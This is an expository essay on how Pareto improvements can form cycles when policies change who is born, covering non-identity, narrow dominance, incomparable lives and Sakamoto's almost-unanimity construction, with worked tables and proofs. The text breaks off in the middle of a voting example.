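# The Pareto principle across generations: how improvements can form cycles, and proposed solutions

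## The Pareto principle, generations and consistent rankings

Under the Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if it is good for some people and bad for no one. Economists usually apply the principle to a fixed group of people, but across generations the group is not fixed, because today's policies affect who will be born. A series of changes, each good for someone and bad for no one, can then lead back to the starting point. Whichever state of the world in the series a government chooses, another one in the series is better.

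Economists have known since the 1960s that the Pareto principle can conflict with other values. Amartya Sen, for instance, proved in 1970 that it conflicts with a minimal guarantee of individual liberty. But Sakamoto (2024) points out in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* that a natural extension of the principle to changing populations can produce cycles even when no other value is involved.

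### Two versions of the principle

A state, in what follows, is a complete history of the world, past, present and future, that a policy could bring about. Each state comes with a list of well-being levels, one number per person. The numbers stand for how well whole lives go, which is also the measure that the philosopher John Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, uses, since people are born and die at different dates. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara exist in all four of these states:

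| State | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| L | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| M | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| N | 20 | 20 | 4 |

Under weak Pareto, one state is better than another if it is better for everyone. This ranks L above K but does not rank M against K, because only Ann gains in M. Under strong Pareto, a state need only be better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, so M also ranks above K. Neither version ranks N against K, because Cara loses a little in N, although Ann and Ben gain a great deal.

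Economists value the principle because it doesn't require them to compare one person's gain with another's. It ranks L above K whether or not Ann's gain is bigger than Ben's, and the ranking would stay the same if all of Ann's numbers were multiplied by a thousand. This mattered to the "new" welfare economists of the 1930s and 1940s, among them John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, who had given up comparing people's utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, that left them with the Pareto principle as the only basis for their judgments. They therefore couldn't judge most of what governments do, since most policies hurt somebody, as the move from K to N hurts Cara.

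Where the principle does apply, it is hard to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a counterexample in which two men both prefer to fight a duel, but their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea because each overrates his own chance of winning. The example depends on uncertainty, and a state, as defined above, already includes the result of the duel, so the objection does not apply to comparisons between states.

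### What makes a ranking consistent

The standard definitions, collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), start from a single relation, "at least as good as". State A is better than B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and unranked if neither is. Four conditions on such a ranking matter here:

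- Completeness: of any two states, at least one is at least as good as the other, so no pair is unranked.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Indifference transitivity: if A and B are equally good, and B and C are equally good, then so are A and C.
- Acyclicity: there is no chain in which each state is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

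Transitivity implies indifference transitivity and acyclicity, but a ranking can be acyclic without being transitive. For example, a drinker might rank a thousand cups of coffee containing from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, each with one grain more than the last. If the drinker cannot taste a one-grain difference, they are indifferent between neighbouring cups but still prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. This ranking violates indifference transitivity, and therefore transitivity. It is still acyclic, because every strict preference is for a cup with less sugar.

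If a ranking is acyclic, every nonempty finite set of states contains at least one state that no other state in the set beats. A chooser can find one by starting with any state in the set and moving to a better one for as long as a better one exists. Acyclicity rules out returning to a state already visited, so in a finite set the moves must stop, and they can stop only at an unbeaten state. Conversely, if a ranking contains a cycle, the set of states in that cycle has no unbeaten member. Sakamoto credits this equivalence to Sen, and *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) contains the same result in a general theory of choice. An unbeaten state need not be better than all the rest, since it may be tied with some of them or unranked against them. An infinite set may have no unbeaten state even without a cycle, as when each state in an endless sequence is better than all those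 before it.

A more famous argument against cycles is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she prefers. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, so she ends with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. This argument depends on extra assumptions, notably that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, however much she has already spent. The argument from choice doesn't depend on these assumptions, and it is the stronger argument when ranking policies.

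With a fixed group of people, Strong Pareto improvements cannot form a cycle. In any chain of such improvements, someone gains at the first step and loses at no later step, so that person ends up better off than at the start, and the chain cannot have returned to its first state. Rankings based on Pareto dominance alone are also transitive, though usually far from complete. Majority voting can produce cycles because a different majority can win each vote, and a voter who gains at one step can lose at the next.

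### Why policies change who exists

The proof above assumes that each person has a well-being level in every state. This is false for future people, because each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, and a different pair would have produced somebody else. Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, noted that a conception only a few seconds earlier or later would almost certainly have involved a different sperm. He wanted a claim that no one would dispute, so he said only that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the actual date, you would in fact never have existed. A few of the philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* question the account of personal identity behind such claims, but most of the debate accepts it.

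Policies change who is born, which philosophers call the non-identity effect. A carbon tax, for example, leads people to travel less, take other jobs, meet other partners and have children at other times. Broome expects that within a few generations, everyone in the world would be a different person from those who would have lived without the policy. Parfit estimated that this would take one or two centuries in a single community, and asked how many of his readers could truly claim that they would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

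### Three kinds of comparison

Parfit sorted choices by whether the same people would exist either way and, if not, whether the same number would. Three cases from Parfit (2017), *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, illustrate these kinds of choice. The lists below cover only the children and use years of life as a rough stand-in for well-being. The symbol ∅ marks a person who never exists in that state.

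| Comparison | Case | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people | Ruth is pregnant and can take a treatment that would double her child's lifespan | (40) | (80) |
| Same number, different people | Clare can conceive now, or wait two months and conceive a different, healthier child | (40, ∅) | (∅, 80) |
| Different numbers | Sarah can have a child who will live to forty, or no child | (40) | (∅) |

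The ordinary Pareto principle applies only to Ruth's choice, where her child gains forty years and nobody loses. Most people would agree with Parfit that Clare ought to wait, but waiting makes neither child better off, because each exists under only one option. Sarah's case depends on whether a life of forty years is better than no life. Comparing one person's levels of wellbeing cannot settle that, because a person who never exists has no level.

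Broome tested two rewordings that might extend the principle to such cases. On the looser one, A is better than B if no one in B is better off in B than in A, and at least one person in B is worse off in B than in A. Let B contain Ann at 5 and a thousand other people at 9, and let A contain Ann at 6 and a thousand quite different people at 1. Only Ann has a level in both, and she is better off in A, so the rule ranks A above B, which is absurd. The stricter wording requires everyone in A to be at least as well off in A as in B. It avoids this result only because it does not apply here, since the thousand new people in A have no level in B. Pairing people by order of birth does not help either. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, object that the millionth person born under one climate policy is not the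 millionth person born under another, so a higher level in that position is not a gain to anybody.

Parfit later divided same-number comparisons into pure cases, where the two states have no one in common, and mixed cases, where they share some people. This overlap makes cycles possible. A rule that counts only the gains and losses of people who exist in both states has nothing to count in a pure case. In a mixed case, it ranks the states by the gains and losses of the people they share, even if they are few, and those people can change from one comparison to the next. Real policies nearly always involve overlap, because the people already alive exist whichever policy a government picks.

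### Anonymity, and three conflicts to keep apart

Another approach is to ignore who occupies which position. Anonymity requires that swapping people between positions makes no difference to a state's value, so (3, 8) and (8, 3) are equally good. Combining anonymity with the Pareto principle ranks many more pairs of states. Strong Pareto alone does not rank (9, 4) against (3, 8), because the second person is worse off in (9, 4). But (9, 4) is better for both people than (8, 3), so any transitive ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity also ranks it above (3, 8).

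Broome extends the requirement to people who never exist, so that ∅, the mark for non-existence, can be swapped between people just as the numbers can. Clare's (40, ∅) is then equally as good as (∅, 40), which is clearly worse than (∅, 80), so she should wait. Parfit had reached the same verdict in 1984 using the principle that, when the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is worse. Broome's extension does not settle Sarah's case, because no swap turns a ∅ into a number.

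Anonymity relies on comparing well-being between people, which the new welfare economists hoped to avoid. Swapping an 8 from one person to another makes sense only if 8 means the same for both. If we accept such comparisons, anonymity and Strong Pareto are consistent as long as the number of people is finite. For example, ranking states by total well-being satisfies both.

Some economists reject anonymity between generations. Kenneth Arrow argued that people may give more weight to those near them in time, much as parents favour their own children. Broome replies that this makes value depend on the date of the judgment, because hardly anyone who counts future lives for less than present ones would also count past lives for more. The ranking then changes as time passes.

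In a cycle, a single ranking made at one date contains a chain that closes on itself. A ranking that changes over time is a different problem, because people who abandon a plan they once judged best may have had transitive rankings on both occasions. With infinitely many generations, there may also be no ranking that combines Strong Pareto with a sufficiently demanding form of equal treatment. Only the cycles that the Pareto principle produces by itself require changing membership. Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, accordingly treats a fixed, finite population as the "core case", where he finds it straightforward to give every generation equal weight. He takes up non-identity, varying numbers and infinite populations as separate departures.

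## How gains to particular people can form a cycle

Three states and three possible people are enough to produce a cycle. In the table, the numbers are well-being levels, and ∅ again marks someone who never exists.

| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | ∅ |
| v | 1 | ∅ | 2 |
| w | ∅ | 2 | 1 |

Only person 1 exists in both u and v, and she is better off in u. Person 2 has no level in v and person 3 has none in u, so neither can be compared. Since person 1 gains in u and no one loses, u seems better than v. By the same reasoning, v seems better than w, because only person 3 exists in both and she is better off in v. Likewise, w seems better than u, because only person 2 exists in both and he is better off in w.

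All three judgments rest on narrow Pareto dominance, under which one state ranks above another if someone who exists in both gains and no one who exists in both loses. Economists call this A-dominance and use it to define A-efficiency in models where parents choose how many children to have. Sakamoto credits the cycle to the philosopher Larry Temkin's *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), which is mainly about Parfit's puzzle over adding extra people to the world. Broome gives the same cycle without numbers, using one letter for a worse sort of life and another for a better one. The cycle therefore requires only that each person prefers the better sort of life, and doesn't depend on comparing one person's well-being with another's.

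### Three plans for a colony

Suppose that a remote colony has three frozen embryos, which would grow into Dora, Emil and Fay. It can raise two of them, the second thirty years after the first, so that an older and a younger generation overlap. It must also decide whether to use most of its supplies early, which favours the older person, or save them for the younger one. It is considering three plans:

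- Plan u: raise Dora and then Emil, and use the supplies early. Dora has 2 and Emil has 1.
- Plan v: raise Dora and then Fay, and save the supplies. Dora has 1 and Fay has 2.
- Plan w: raise Emil and then Fay, and use the supplies early. Emil has 2 and Fay has 1.

An embryo grows into the same person whenever the colony implants it, so it is clear who exists under each plan. If the colony starts with plan u, it can switch to w, which is better for Emil. It can then switch to v, which is better for Fay, and then back to u, which is better for Dora. None of these switches is worse for anyone who exists both before and after it.

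With a fixed group of people, Dora's gain would have to be matched by a loss at another step. As the colony moves from u to w to v and back to u, her level goes from 2 to ∅ to 1 to 2, where ∅ means she is absent from the plan. She gains one unit at the last step. Her level falls from 2 to 1 over the first two steps, but neither step counts as a loss because each compares a level with the absence of one.

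The same reasoning limits where these cycles can occur. Anyone who exists in every state of a cycle must be equally well off in each, since otherwise she would be worse off after some step, and narrow dominance would not hold there. Adding a billion people at level 9 under all three plans would leave the colony's cycle intact, but adding one colonist who exists under all three and is slightly better off under one would break it. Most real policies affect people already alive at least slightly, so exact cycles are probably uncommon among the options governments compare. But a principle about which states are better has to hold for every set of states, including sets in which living people are equally well off in every state.

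Narrow dominance also gives absurd results in single comparisons, as Broome's looser wording of the Pareto principle did. In an example of Sakamoto's, it implies that an outcome with one person at wellbeing level 9.1 would be better than one with a billion people, including her, at level 9.

Sakamoto does not think the three-person cycle is the most serious problem for the Pareto principle, because each comparison in it rests on a gain to one person out of three, which is far from unanimity. He also constructs cycles in which everyone but one person gains at every step. Ignoring people's identities would remove the three-person cycle. Each plan has one person at 2, one at 1 and one who never exists, so all three plans are equally good under Broome's extended form of anonymity.

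### What else is on the table

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) states the Pareto principle only for outcomes that contain the same people, so it does not rank any two of the colony's plans. His Narrow Person-Affecting View does rank them. On this view, we should make people as well off as possible if they will exist whatever we choose. We should ignore people whose existence depends on our choice, except to avoid harming them. Such a person is harmed only if she would exist and be better off under another available option.

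If only two of the colony's plans are available, this view agrees with narrow dominance. Between u and v, for example, Dora exists either way and does better in u, while Emil and Fay are not harmed because each exists under only one of the two plans. When all three plans are available, however, they tie. No one exists under all three, so the first part of the view applies to no one. By the second part, each plan harms one person by one unit. Plan u harms Emil, who could have had 2 in w, plan v harms Dora, and plan w harms Fay.

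A colony that followed this view could pick any of the three plans, so it would avoid the problem that every option is worse than another. But if plan w became impossible, u would become strictly better than v, although neither had changed. Temkin accepts that how two outcomes compare can depend on what else is available, and this is part of his case against transitivity. He concedes that the view is implausible in cases like Clare's, where the choice is between different possible children, but finds it plausible in many others.

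### Whose preferences count

Broome defines dominance by what people prefer rather than by how well off they are. This allows a living person to prefer the state she lives in to one in which she never exists, even if not existing has no level of well-being. Because someone's preferences may depend on the life she leads, we also have to decide whose preferences count, and in which state. Broome considers three versions of dominance.

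| Version | State A dominates state B if |
|---|---|
| From above | At least one person in A prefers A to B, and no one in A prefers B to A, going by the preferences people have in A |
| From below | At least one person in B prefers A to B, and no one in B prefers B to A, going by the preferences people have in B |
| Narrow | At least one person who exists in both states prefers A to B in both, and no one who exists in both prefers B to A in either |

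He wants dominance to be asymmetric, meaning that two states can't each dominate the other, and to be free of cycles. None of the three versions guarantees both.

Dominance from above is not always asymmetric, even in ordinary situations. Suppose states A and B have no one in common, and everyone in each is glad to be alive. Everyone in A prefers A to B, and everyone in B prefers B to A, so each state dominates the other from above. Two different policies would lead to populations much like these after their effects on who is conceived had spread for a few centuries. Dominance from above can also form cycles. If Dora, Emil and Fay would each be glad to exist, everyone alive under plan u prefers u to v, everyone alive under v prefers v to w, and everyone alive under w prefers w to u.

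Dominance from below fails to be asymmetric when the people in each state prefer the other one. Broome suggests this may not happen in practice, because people adapt to their circumstances and tend to favour the state they are in more than people elsewhere favour it. If people in B prefer A even though they are used to B, then people in A, who are used to A, should prefer A too, so B would not dominate A in return. He thinks adaptation might also rule out cycles, but says he doesn't know how to show this. In any case, he would rather not rest the concept of efficiency on a contingent fact about human psychology.

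Adaptation also has limits. Suppose A contains one person who wishes she had never been born, and B contains a different person who wishes the same. Each would prefer the other state because she would not exist in it, so each state dominates the other from below.

Cycles can't form under the stronger assumption that everyone's preferences are stable and can be represented by levels, and that everyone prefers any state in which she exists to any state in which she doesn't. State A can then dominate B from below only if everyone in B also exists in A, since anyone left out would prefer B. Along a chain of such improvements, people can join but no one can leave. A cycle has to return to its original membership, so no one can have joined either, and with fixed membership there are no cycles. But under this assumption, dominance from below ranks very few states. It leaves the colony's three plans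 unranked, because every switch removes somebody, and it can't be used to recommend any policy that changes who is born.

Narrow dominance is always asymmetric, because if someone who exists in both states prefers A in both, B cannot narrowly dominate A. Narrow dominance can still form cycles, as in the colony example.

### One person with changing preferences

Broome also gives a cycle of narrow dominance that involves only one person, who exists in all three states. Her ranking of the states depends on which one she lives in.

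| State she lives in | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

Narrow dominance compares A with B using her preferences in A and in B. She prefers A to B in both, so A dominates B. She prefers B to C both in B and in C, so B dominates C. She prefers C to A both in C and in A, so C dominates A.

In each comparison, the preferences she would have in the third state go the other way. If she lived in C, for instance, she would prefer B to A. But narrow dominance doesn't count those preferences when comparing A with B, just as it doesn't count Fay's preferences about a plan in which she never exists. If each of the three rankings counted as one vote on each pair, the result would be the standard cycle of majority voting, with every pair decided by two votes to one.

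This cycle depends on judging states by preferences. A single person could not generate a cycle if each state gave her a fixed level of well-being, whatever her tastes. The cycle may still matter for policies with long-term effects, since a policy can change what later generations want as well as who is in them. Broome sets the problem aside by assuming that each person has the same preferences in every state in which she exists, and the rest of this section makes the same assumption.

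### "At least as well off" and "not worse off"

Strong Pareto yields none of the colony's comparisons, because it requires the better state to be at least as good for everyone. Fay exists in plan v but not in plan u. If not existing has no level, then u is neither better nor worse for her than v, nor equally good. So u is not at least as good for her as v, and Strong Pareto does not rank the two plans. Narrow dominance ranks them because it requires only that no one be worse off.

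Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, call the principle with "not worse" Super-Strong Pareto. They state it for anything that can be good in several respects, which they call dimensions, and treat each person's welfare as one possible dimension. On Super-Strong Pareto, A is better overall than B if A is better on some dimension and not worse on any. For example, suppose a family trip to the beach is cheaper than brunch with friends, and in every other respect neither outing is better, but they aren't equally good either. Super-Strong Pareto ranks the beach trip higher, whereas Strong Pareto does not rank the two.

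If any two levels on a dimension can be ranked, "not worse" and "at least as good" mean the same thing, and the two principles agree. They differ only when some levels are unranked. Hedden and Muñoz argue that Super-Strong Pareto is then false, using a cycle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose that neither a certain life as a philosophy professor nor a certain life as a journalist is better, and that they are not equally good. Suppose also that a slightly better version of the professor's life, marked with a plus, is still unranked against the journalist's. Ann, Ben and Cara exist in all three states:

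| State | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | journalist | professor | professor+ |
| Q | professor+ | journalist | professor |
| R | professor | professor+ | journalist |

Cara is better off in P than in Q, while Ann and Ben are each a professor in one of these states and a journalist in the other, and those lives can't be ranked. So Super-Strong Pareto ranks P above Q. Likewise, it ranks Q above R because Ann is better off in Q, and R above P because Ben is better off in R. If we replace "journalist" with ∅, "professor" with 1 and "professor+" with 2, we get the colony's cycle with the people in a different order. Someone can therefore lack a ranking between two states either because she doesn't exist in one of them or because her prospects in them are incomparable.

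The example assumes that a small improvement to the professor's life doesn't make it better than the journalist's. If it did, Ann would be worse off in P than in Q, and P would no longer beat Q. The assumption is natural for people who think the careers are unranked. If the careers were exactly tied, a small pay rise should make the professor's life the better one, but it doesn't seem to.

This gives us a reason to reject Super-Strong Pareto that is unrelated to cycles. Suppose that Ann would be a professor in one state and a journalist in another, and that Ben would be equally well off in both. If we give Ben an extra cent in the first state, Super-Strong Pareto ranks that state higher. If we move the cent to the second state, the ranking reverses. So a cent for Ben would decide between states that differ in Ann's whole career. That would make sense if the two careers were exactly equally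 good for Ann, but we assumed that they were not.

A case from Parfit counts even more strongly against applying the principle to people who might never exist. Suppose everyone alive could live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children, and they all choose to do so. History ends when they die. If the longer lives are better for all of them, Super-Strong Pareto implies that this outcome is better than one in which history continues, because the people who would otherwise have lived have no level of well-being and so are not worse off. Parfit thought that an early end to history would probably be very much worse, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

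Parfit used the case to argue against a weaker principle, that an outcome can't be worse if it would be worse for no one. Applied to the colony, this principle implies only that u is not worse than v, v is not worse than w, and w is not worse than u. These claims are consistent, since the plans could all be equally good or all be unranked. The cycle appears only when we add that an outcome must be better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

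### The argument that no one could object

The main argument for Super-Strong Pareto is also the most familiar argument for Strong Pareto. Hedden and Muñoz call it the No Objection Argument. For people's welfare, it goes like this:

1. If A is better than B for someone, that counts in favour of A.
2. If A is not worse than B for anyone, then no one can object to choosing A over B, so nothing defeats the point in A's favour.
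3. A point in favour that nothing defeats is decisive.
4. So if A is better than B for someone and not worse for anyone, A is better overall.

The argument does not require A to be at least as good as B for everyone, so if it works, it establishes Super-Strong Pareto as well as Strong Pareto. Hedden and Muñoz think Hare's cycle refutes Super-Strong Pareto, so they conclude that the argument must contain a mistake.

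They accept the first premise and agree that a person for whom A and B are unranked has no objection to choosing A. They think the mistake is to infer from this that nothing counts against A being better. On their account, the fact that two states are unranked for someone can count in favour of the states being unranked overall. Cara's gain in P counts towards P being better than Q, but the fact that P and Q are unranked for Ann and Ben counts against it, even though neither could complain if we chose P.

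The reply depends on distinguishing what we may choose from what is better, which seems right. A parent who can't rank two schools may choose either without giving anyone grounds for complaint, but that doesn't make the chosen school better. The colony example also shows that checking whether anyone can object doesn't help much in deciding what to choose. When all three plans are available, none passes this test, because Emil can object to u, Dora to v and Fay to w.

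Hedden and Muñoz still want to keep Strong Pareto, so they give a different argument for it. They define a dimension as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value responds. For example, closeness to the ideal amount of courage may be a dimension of virtue, but courage itself is not if people can have too much of it. If overall value responds to each dimension, improving a thing on one of them makes it better overall when everything else is equal. Two things that are unranked on a dimension are not equal on it, so the argument supports Strong Pareto but no stronger principle.

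Their objection to Super-Strong Pareto assumes that betterness can't form cycles. They call such cycles intolerable, but acknowledge that some philosophers, such as Temkin, may be willing to accept them. For those philosophers, Hare's example doesn't refute Super-Strong Pareto. The argument about Ben's cent doesn't depend on ruling out cycles.

### Careers that cannot be ranked

Sakamoto gives another cycle among people who all exist. Three gifted people could each become an outstanding scholar, artisan or artist. None of them can say which career would be best, but within a career each prefers rank A+ to A, and A to A−, according to income and awards. Even an A+ position in one career is not better than an A− position in another. Sakamoto compares six allocations, and each is better than the next for two of the three people. The last column shows the person who can't compare the two allocations.

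| Allocation | Ann | Ben | Cara | Can't compare it with the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scholar A | artisan A+ | artist A− | Cara |
| 2 | scholar A− | artisan A | scholar A+ | Ann |
| 3 | artist A+ | artisan A− | scholar A | Ben |
| 4 | artist A | artist A+ | scholar A− | Cara |
| 5 | artist A− | artist A | artist A+ | Ann |
| 6 | scholar A+ | artist A− | artist A | Ben |

Allocation 6 is better than allocation 1 for Ann, who ranks higher as a scholar in allocation 6, and for Cara, who ranks higher there as an artist. Ben can't compare an A− career as an artist with an A+ career as an artisan. Super-Strong Pareto therefore ranks each allocation above the next, and the sixth above the first.

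Ann's career shows how a series of improvements can return to its starting point. Starting from allocation 5, she rises from artist A− to artist A and then artist A+. At allocation 2 she becomes a scholar at rank A−, and she rises to scholar A+ by allocation 6. The next improvement makes her an artist at A− again. She gains at every step within a career. Each change of career offsets those gains by moving her from the top of one career to the bottom of another, but she cannot call this a loss. Dora's disappearance from the colony's plans has the same effect.

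The cycle depends on an A+ scholar being no better off than an A− artist, which may seem too much to assume. If Ann were better off as the scholar, she would lose in the move from allocation 6 to allocation 5, and the cycle would break. But Sakamoto notes that the gains in his constructions can be as small as we like, so a cycle can arise even if people can rank all careers except those of nearly equal merit. To rule out cycles by ranking careers, we would have to assume that people can always rank their prospects, however close in value they are.

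The same structure can arise within one person's life. Sakamoto also describes six combinations of education, health and housing. Some of the options within a respect can't be ranked against each other, such as a flat in London and one of roughly the same size in Boston. Each combination is better than the next in two of the three respects and can't be compared with it in the third, and the sixth is better than the first in the same way. If we applied Super-Strong Pareto to the parts of a person's well-being, we could get a cycle without comparing her with anyone else.

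Unranked lives also create a problem for the person-affecting restriction, the idea that one state can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Nebel argues that when some welfare levels can't be ranked, the restriction conflicts with minimal requirements of impartial beneficence, even if the population is fixed. The two careers in Hare's example show how. Suppose that Ann is a professor and Ben a journalist in one state, while in another Ann is a journalist and Ben has the slightly better professor's life. Neither is better off in the second state, because even the slightly better professor's life can't be ranked against the journalist's. Under anonymity, swapping their lives in the first state makes no difference to how good it is. After the swap, Ann is a journalist and Ben an ordinary professor. The second state is better than this for Ben and the same for Ann. By Strong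 Pareto and transitivity, it is therefore better than the first state, although it is better for neither Ann nor Ben.

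## Cycles when everyone but one person gains

The colony's cycle is easy to discount because only one of three possible people gains at each step. Sakamoto asked whether cycles would still occur if nearly everyone had to gain. For a group of n possible people, he considered a principle that applies only when n − 1 of them are better off in one state than in another and the last person exists in only one of the two. He calls it minimal almost weak Pareto, though "the almost-unanimity principle" is plainer. The principle produces cycles for any group of two or more possible people.

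### Reading the principle

Under Sakamoto's formula, state u is better than state v if everyone except some person j has a higher level in u, and j's level in v is not at least as high as j's level in u. If j has a level in both states, j must also be better off in u, so the formula reduces to weak Pareto. It goes beyond weak Pareto only when j lacks a level in at least one state.

In words, he describes j as someone who weakly prefers u or who "does not exist in both of the profiles". This could mean that j exists in neither state or in only one. The proof works only if j exists in one. If j existed in neither, the two states would contain the same people, all of whom gain, and gains to a fixed group can't form a cycle. "Weakly prefers" is also misleading because it includes someone equally well off in both states, whom the formula excludes.

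Sakamoto deliberately requires the principle to hold for only one group. If it held for groups of every size, we could start with a billion people at a high level of wellbeing, remove one person and make everyone else very slightly better off, and repeat this until one person was left, a little better off than at the start. By transitivity, that last state would be better than the first. Fixing n stops this argument after one removal.

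### The eight-state example

Sakamoto's example has four possible people, two labelled "present" and two "future". We compare each state with the next, and state 8 with state 1. The last column shows who exists in only one of the two states compared.

| State | Person 1 (present) | Person 2 (present) | Person 3 (future) | Person 4 (future) | Exists in only one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
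| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | ∅ | Person 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | Person 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | ∅ | 6 | Person 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | Person 2 |
| 5 | 2 | ∅ | 6 | 4 | Person 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Person 1 |
| 7 | ∅ | 6 | 4 | 2 | Person 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Person 4 |

State 1 is one unit better than state 2 for each of persons 1, 2 and 3, and person 4 doesn't exist in state 1. State 2 is better than state 3 for persons 1, 2 and 4, and person 3 doesn't exist in state 3. The pattern continues down the table to state 8, which is better than state 1 for persons 1, 2 and 3, and person 4 doesn't exist in state 1. Whichever state a planner picks, the principle ranks another above it.

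### The proof for any number of people

The general proof uses 2n states. In each one, the n people occupy every second position on a circle of 2n positions, one marked ∅ and the others marked with the levels from 1 to 2n − 1 in order. From each state to the next, everyone moves down one position, so a person at level 1 goes to ∅ and a person at ∅ goes to the top level, 2n − 1.

1. If we count ∅ as 0, the people in any one state occupy either all the even positions or all the odd ones.
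2. If they are on the even positions, one person is at ∅. After the move, that person is at the top level and everyone else is one level worse off.
3. If they are on the odd positions, one person is at level 1. After the move, that person is at ∅ and everyone else is one level worse off.
4. In both cases, n − 1 people were better off before the move and the remaining person exists on only one side of it. The principle therefore ranks each state above the next.
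5. After 2n moves, everyone is back where they started, so the ranking contains a cycle.

With two people, the states are (2, ∅), (1, 3), (∅, 2) and (3, 1). With a thousand people, the cycle has 2,000 states, and 999 people gain at every step. Sakamoto's proof gives each person a separate scale and uses only the order of the levels on it, so the levels don't have to be evenly spaced, and a 7 for one person need not mean the same as a 7 for another.

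### Additions and removals

Going up the table, from each state to the one above it, every move is an improvement according to the principle. The moves are of two sorts:

- Four moves add a person at level 1 while the other three people gain one unit each. An example is the move from state 3 to state 2, which adds person 3.
- Four moves remove the person at level 7 while the other three gain one unit each. An example is the move from state 2 to state 1, which removes person 4.

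"Removing" someone here means that she never exists, not that anyone kills her. Starting from state 1, person 4 is added at level 1 in state 8, rises by one unit at each move to 7 in state 2, and is then removed. The other three follow the same course at different times. Each person's six gains count as improvements under the principle, but her fall from 7 back to 1 never counts as a loss because she is absent in between.

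Anonymity shortens the cycle. States 2, 4, 6 and 8 all contain four people, at levels 1, 3, 5 and 7, so anonymity implies that they are equally good. But state 8 is better than state 1, and state 1 is better than state 2. Transitivity then implies that state 8 is better than state 2, which contradicts anonymity.

This shorter loop doesn't violate acyclicity, which rules out only loops where every step is a strict improvement. It violates a stronger condition called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules* (Okumura, 2023) defines this condition as requiring that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last cannot be better than the first. The chain from state 2 to state 8 to state 1 breaks this rule. Transitivity implies Suzumura consistency, which implies acyclicity.

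If we also let ∅ move between people, states 1, 3, 5 and 7 are equally good, since each contains three people at levels 2, 4 and 6. The eight states then reduce to two distributions: three people at levels 2, 4 and 6, and four people at levels 1, 3, 5 and 7. The principle ranks each distribution above the other, depending on who holds which level. An impartial ranking must compare the two distributions the same way every time, so it rejects at least half of the eight improvements.

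Sakamoto does not rely on this shortcut because he considers ordinary anonymity too strong unless we can compare different people's well-being. The full cycle of eight states needs no such comparison.

### Why someone who always exists would block the cycle

Nobody exists in all eight states. Person 1 is missing from state 7, person 2 from state 5, person 3 from state 3 and person 4 from state 1. If someone in the group existed in every state, she could never be the exception, so she would have to gain at every step. She would then be better off at the end of the cycle than at the start, which is impossible because the cycle ends in the state where it began. One such person is therefore enough to block any cycle under this principle.

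Under narrow dominance, a person who always exists blocks a cycle only if her level varies, but under the almost-unanimity principle she blocks it even if her level stays the same, because the principle then doesn't apply.

The same reasoning gives the length of the shortest cycle. Each of the n people must be absent from at least one state, so each must leave at one step and return at another. Only one person can arrive or leave at each step. A cycle therefore needs at least 2n steps, and Sakamoto's construction has 2n.

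The blocking argument also makes the label "present" awkward. Everyone who is alive today or has already died exists in every complete history that a government can still bring about, but persons 1 and 2 are each missing from one of the states. For the example to describe a real choice, they would have to be people not yet conceived, such as children who might be born in the next few years.

Sakamoto suggests thinking of traffic or public health policies that affect how many people die. Such policies mostly change how long people live, not whether they ever exist. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) distinguishes the population at a particular time from the timeless population, which includes everyone who ever lives. A fatal car accident doesn't remove the victim from the timeless population, although it may prevent the births of her descendants.

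We could reply that only the people affected by a choice should count, so it is enough for almost all of them to gain. That seems reasonable, and it allows the cycle to return whenever everyone else is equally well off in all eight states. But each step then no longer has nearly unanimous support in the ordinary sense, because three people gain and billions of others are unaffected.

### The parallel with voting

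Suppose we replace every ∅ in the table with 0 and treat the four people as voters. Sakamoto points out that the states then form a cycle even under a voting rule that requires n − 1 votes, here three of four. The four additions pass unanimously, because even the person added gains, going from 0 to 1. The four removals pass by three votes to one, because the person removed drops from 7 to 0. In the population version, no one is outvoted, because the person who disappears has no level to compare with the 7.

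Voting cycles can be shorter. Imagine four heirs dividing £12,000, with shares in thousands of pounds:

| Division | Heir 1 | Heir 2 | Heir 3 | Heir 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

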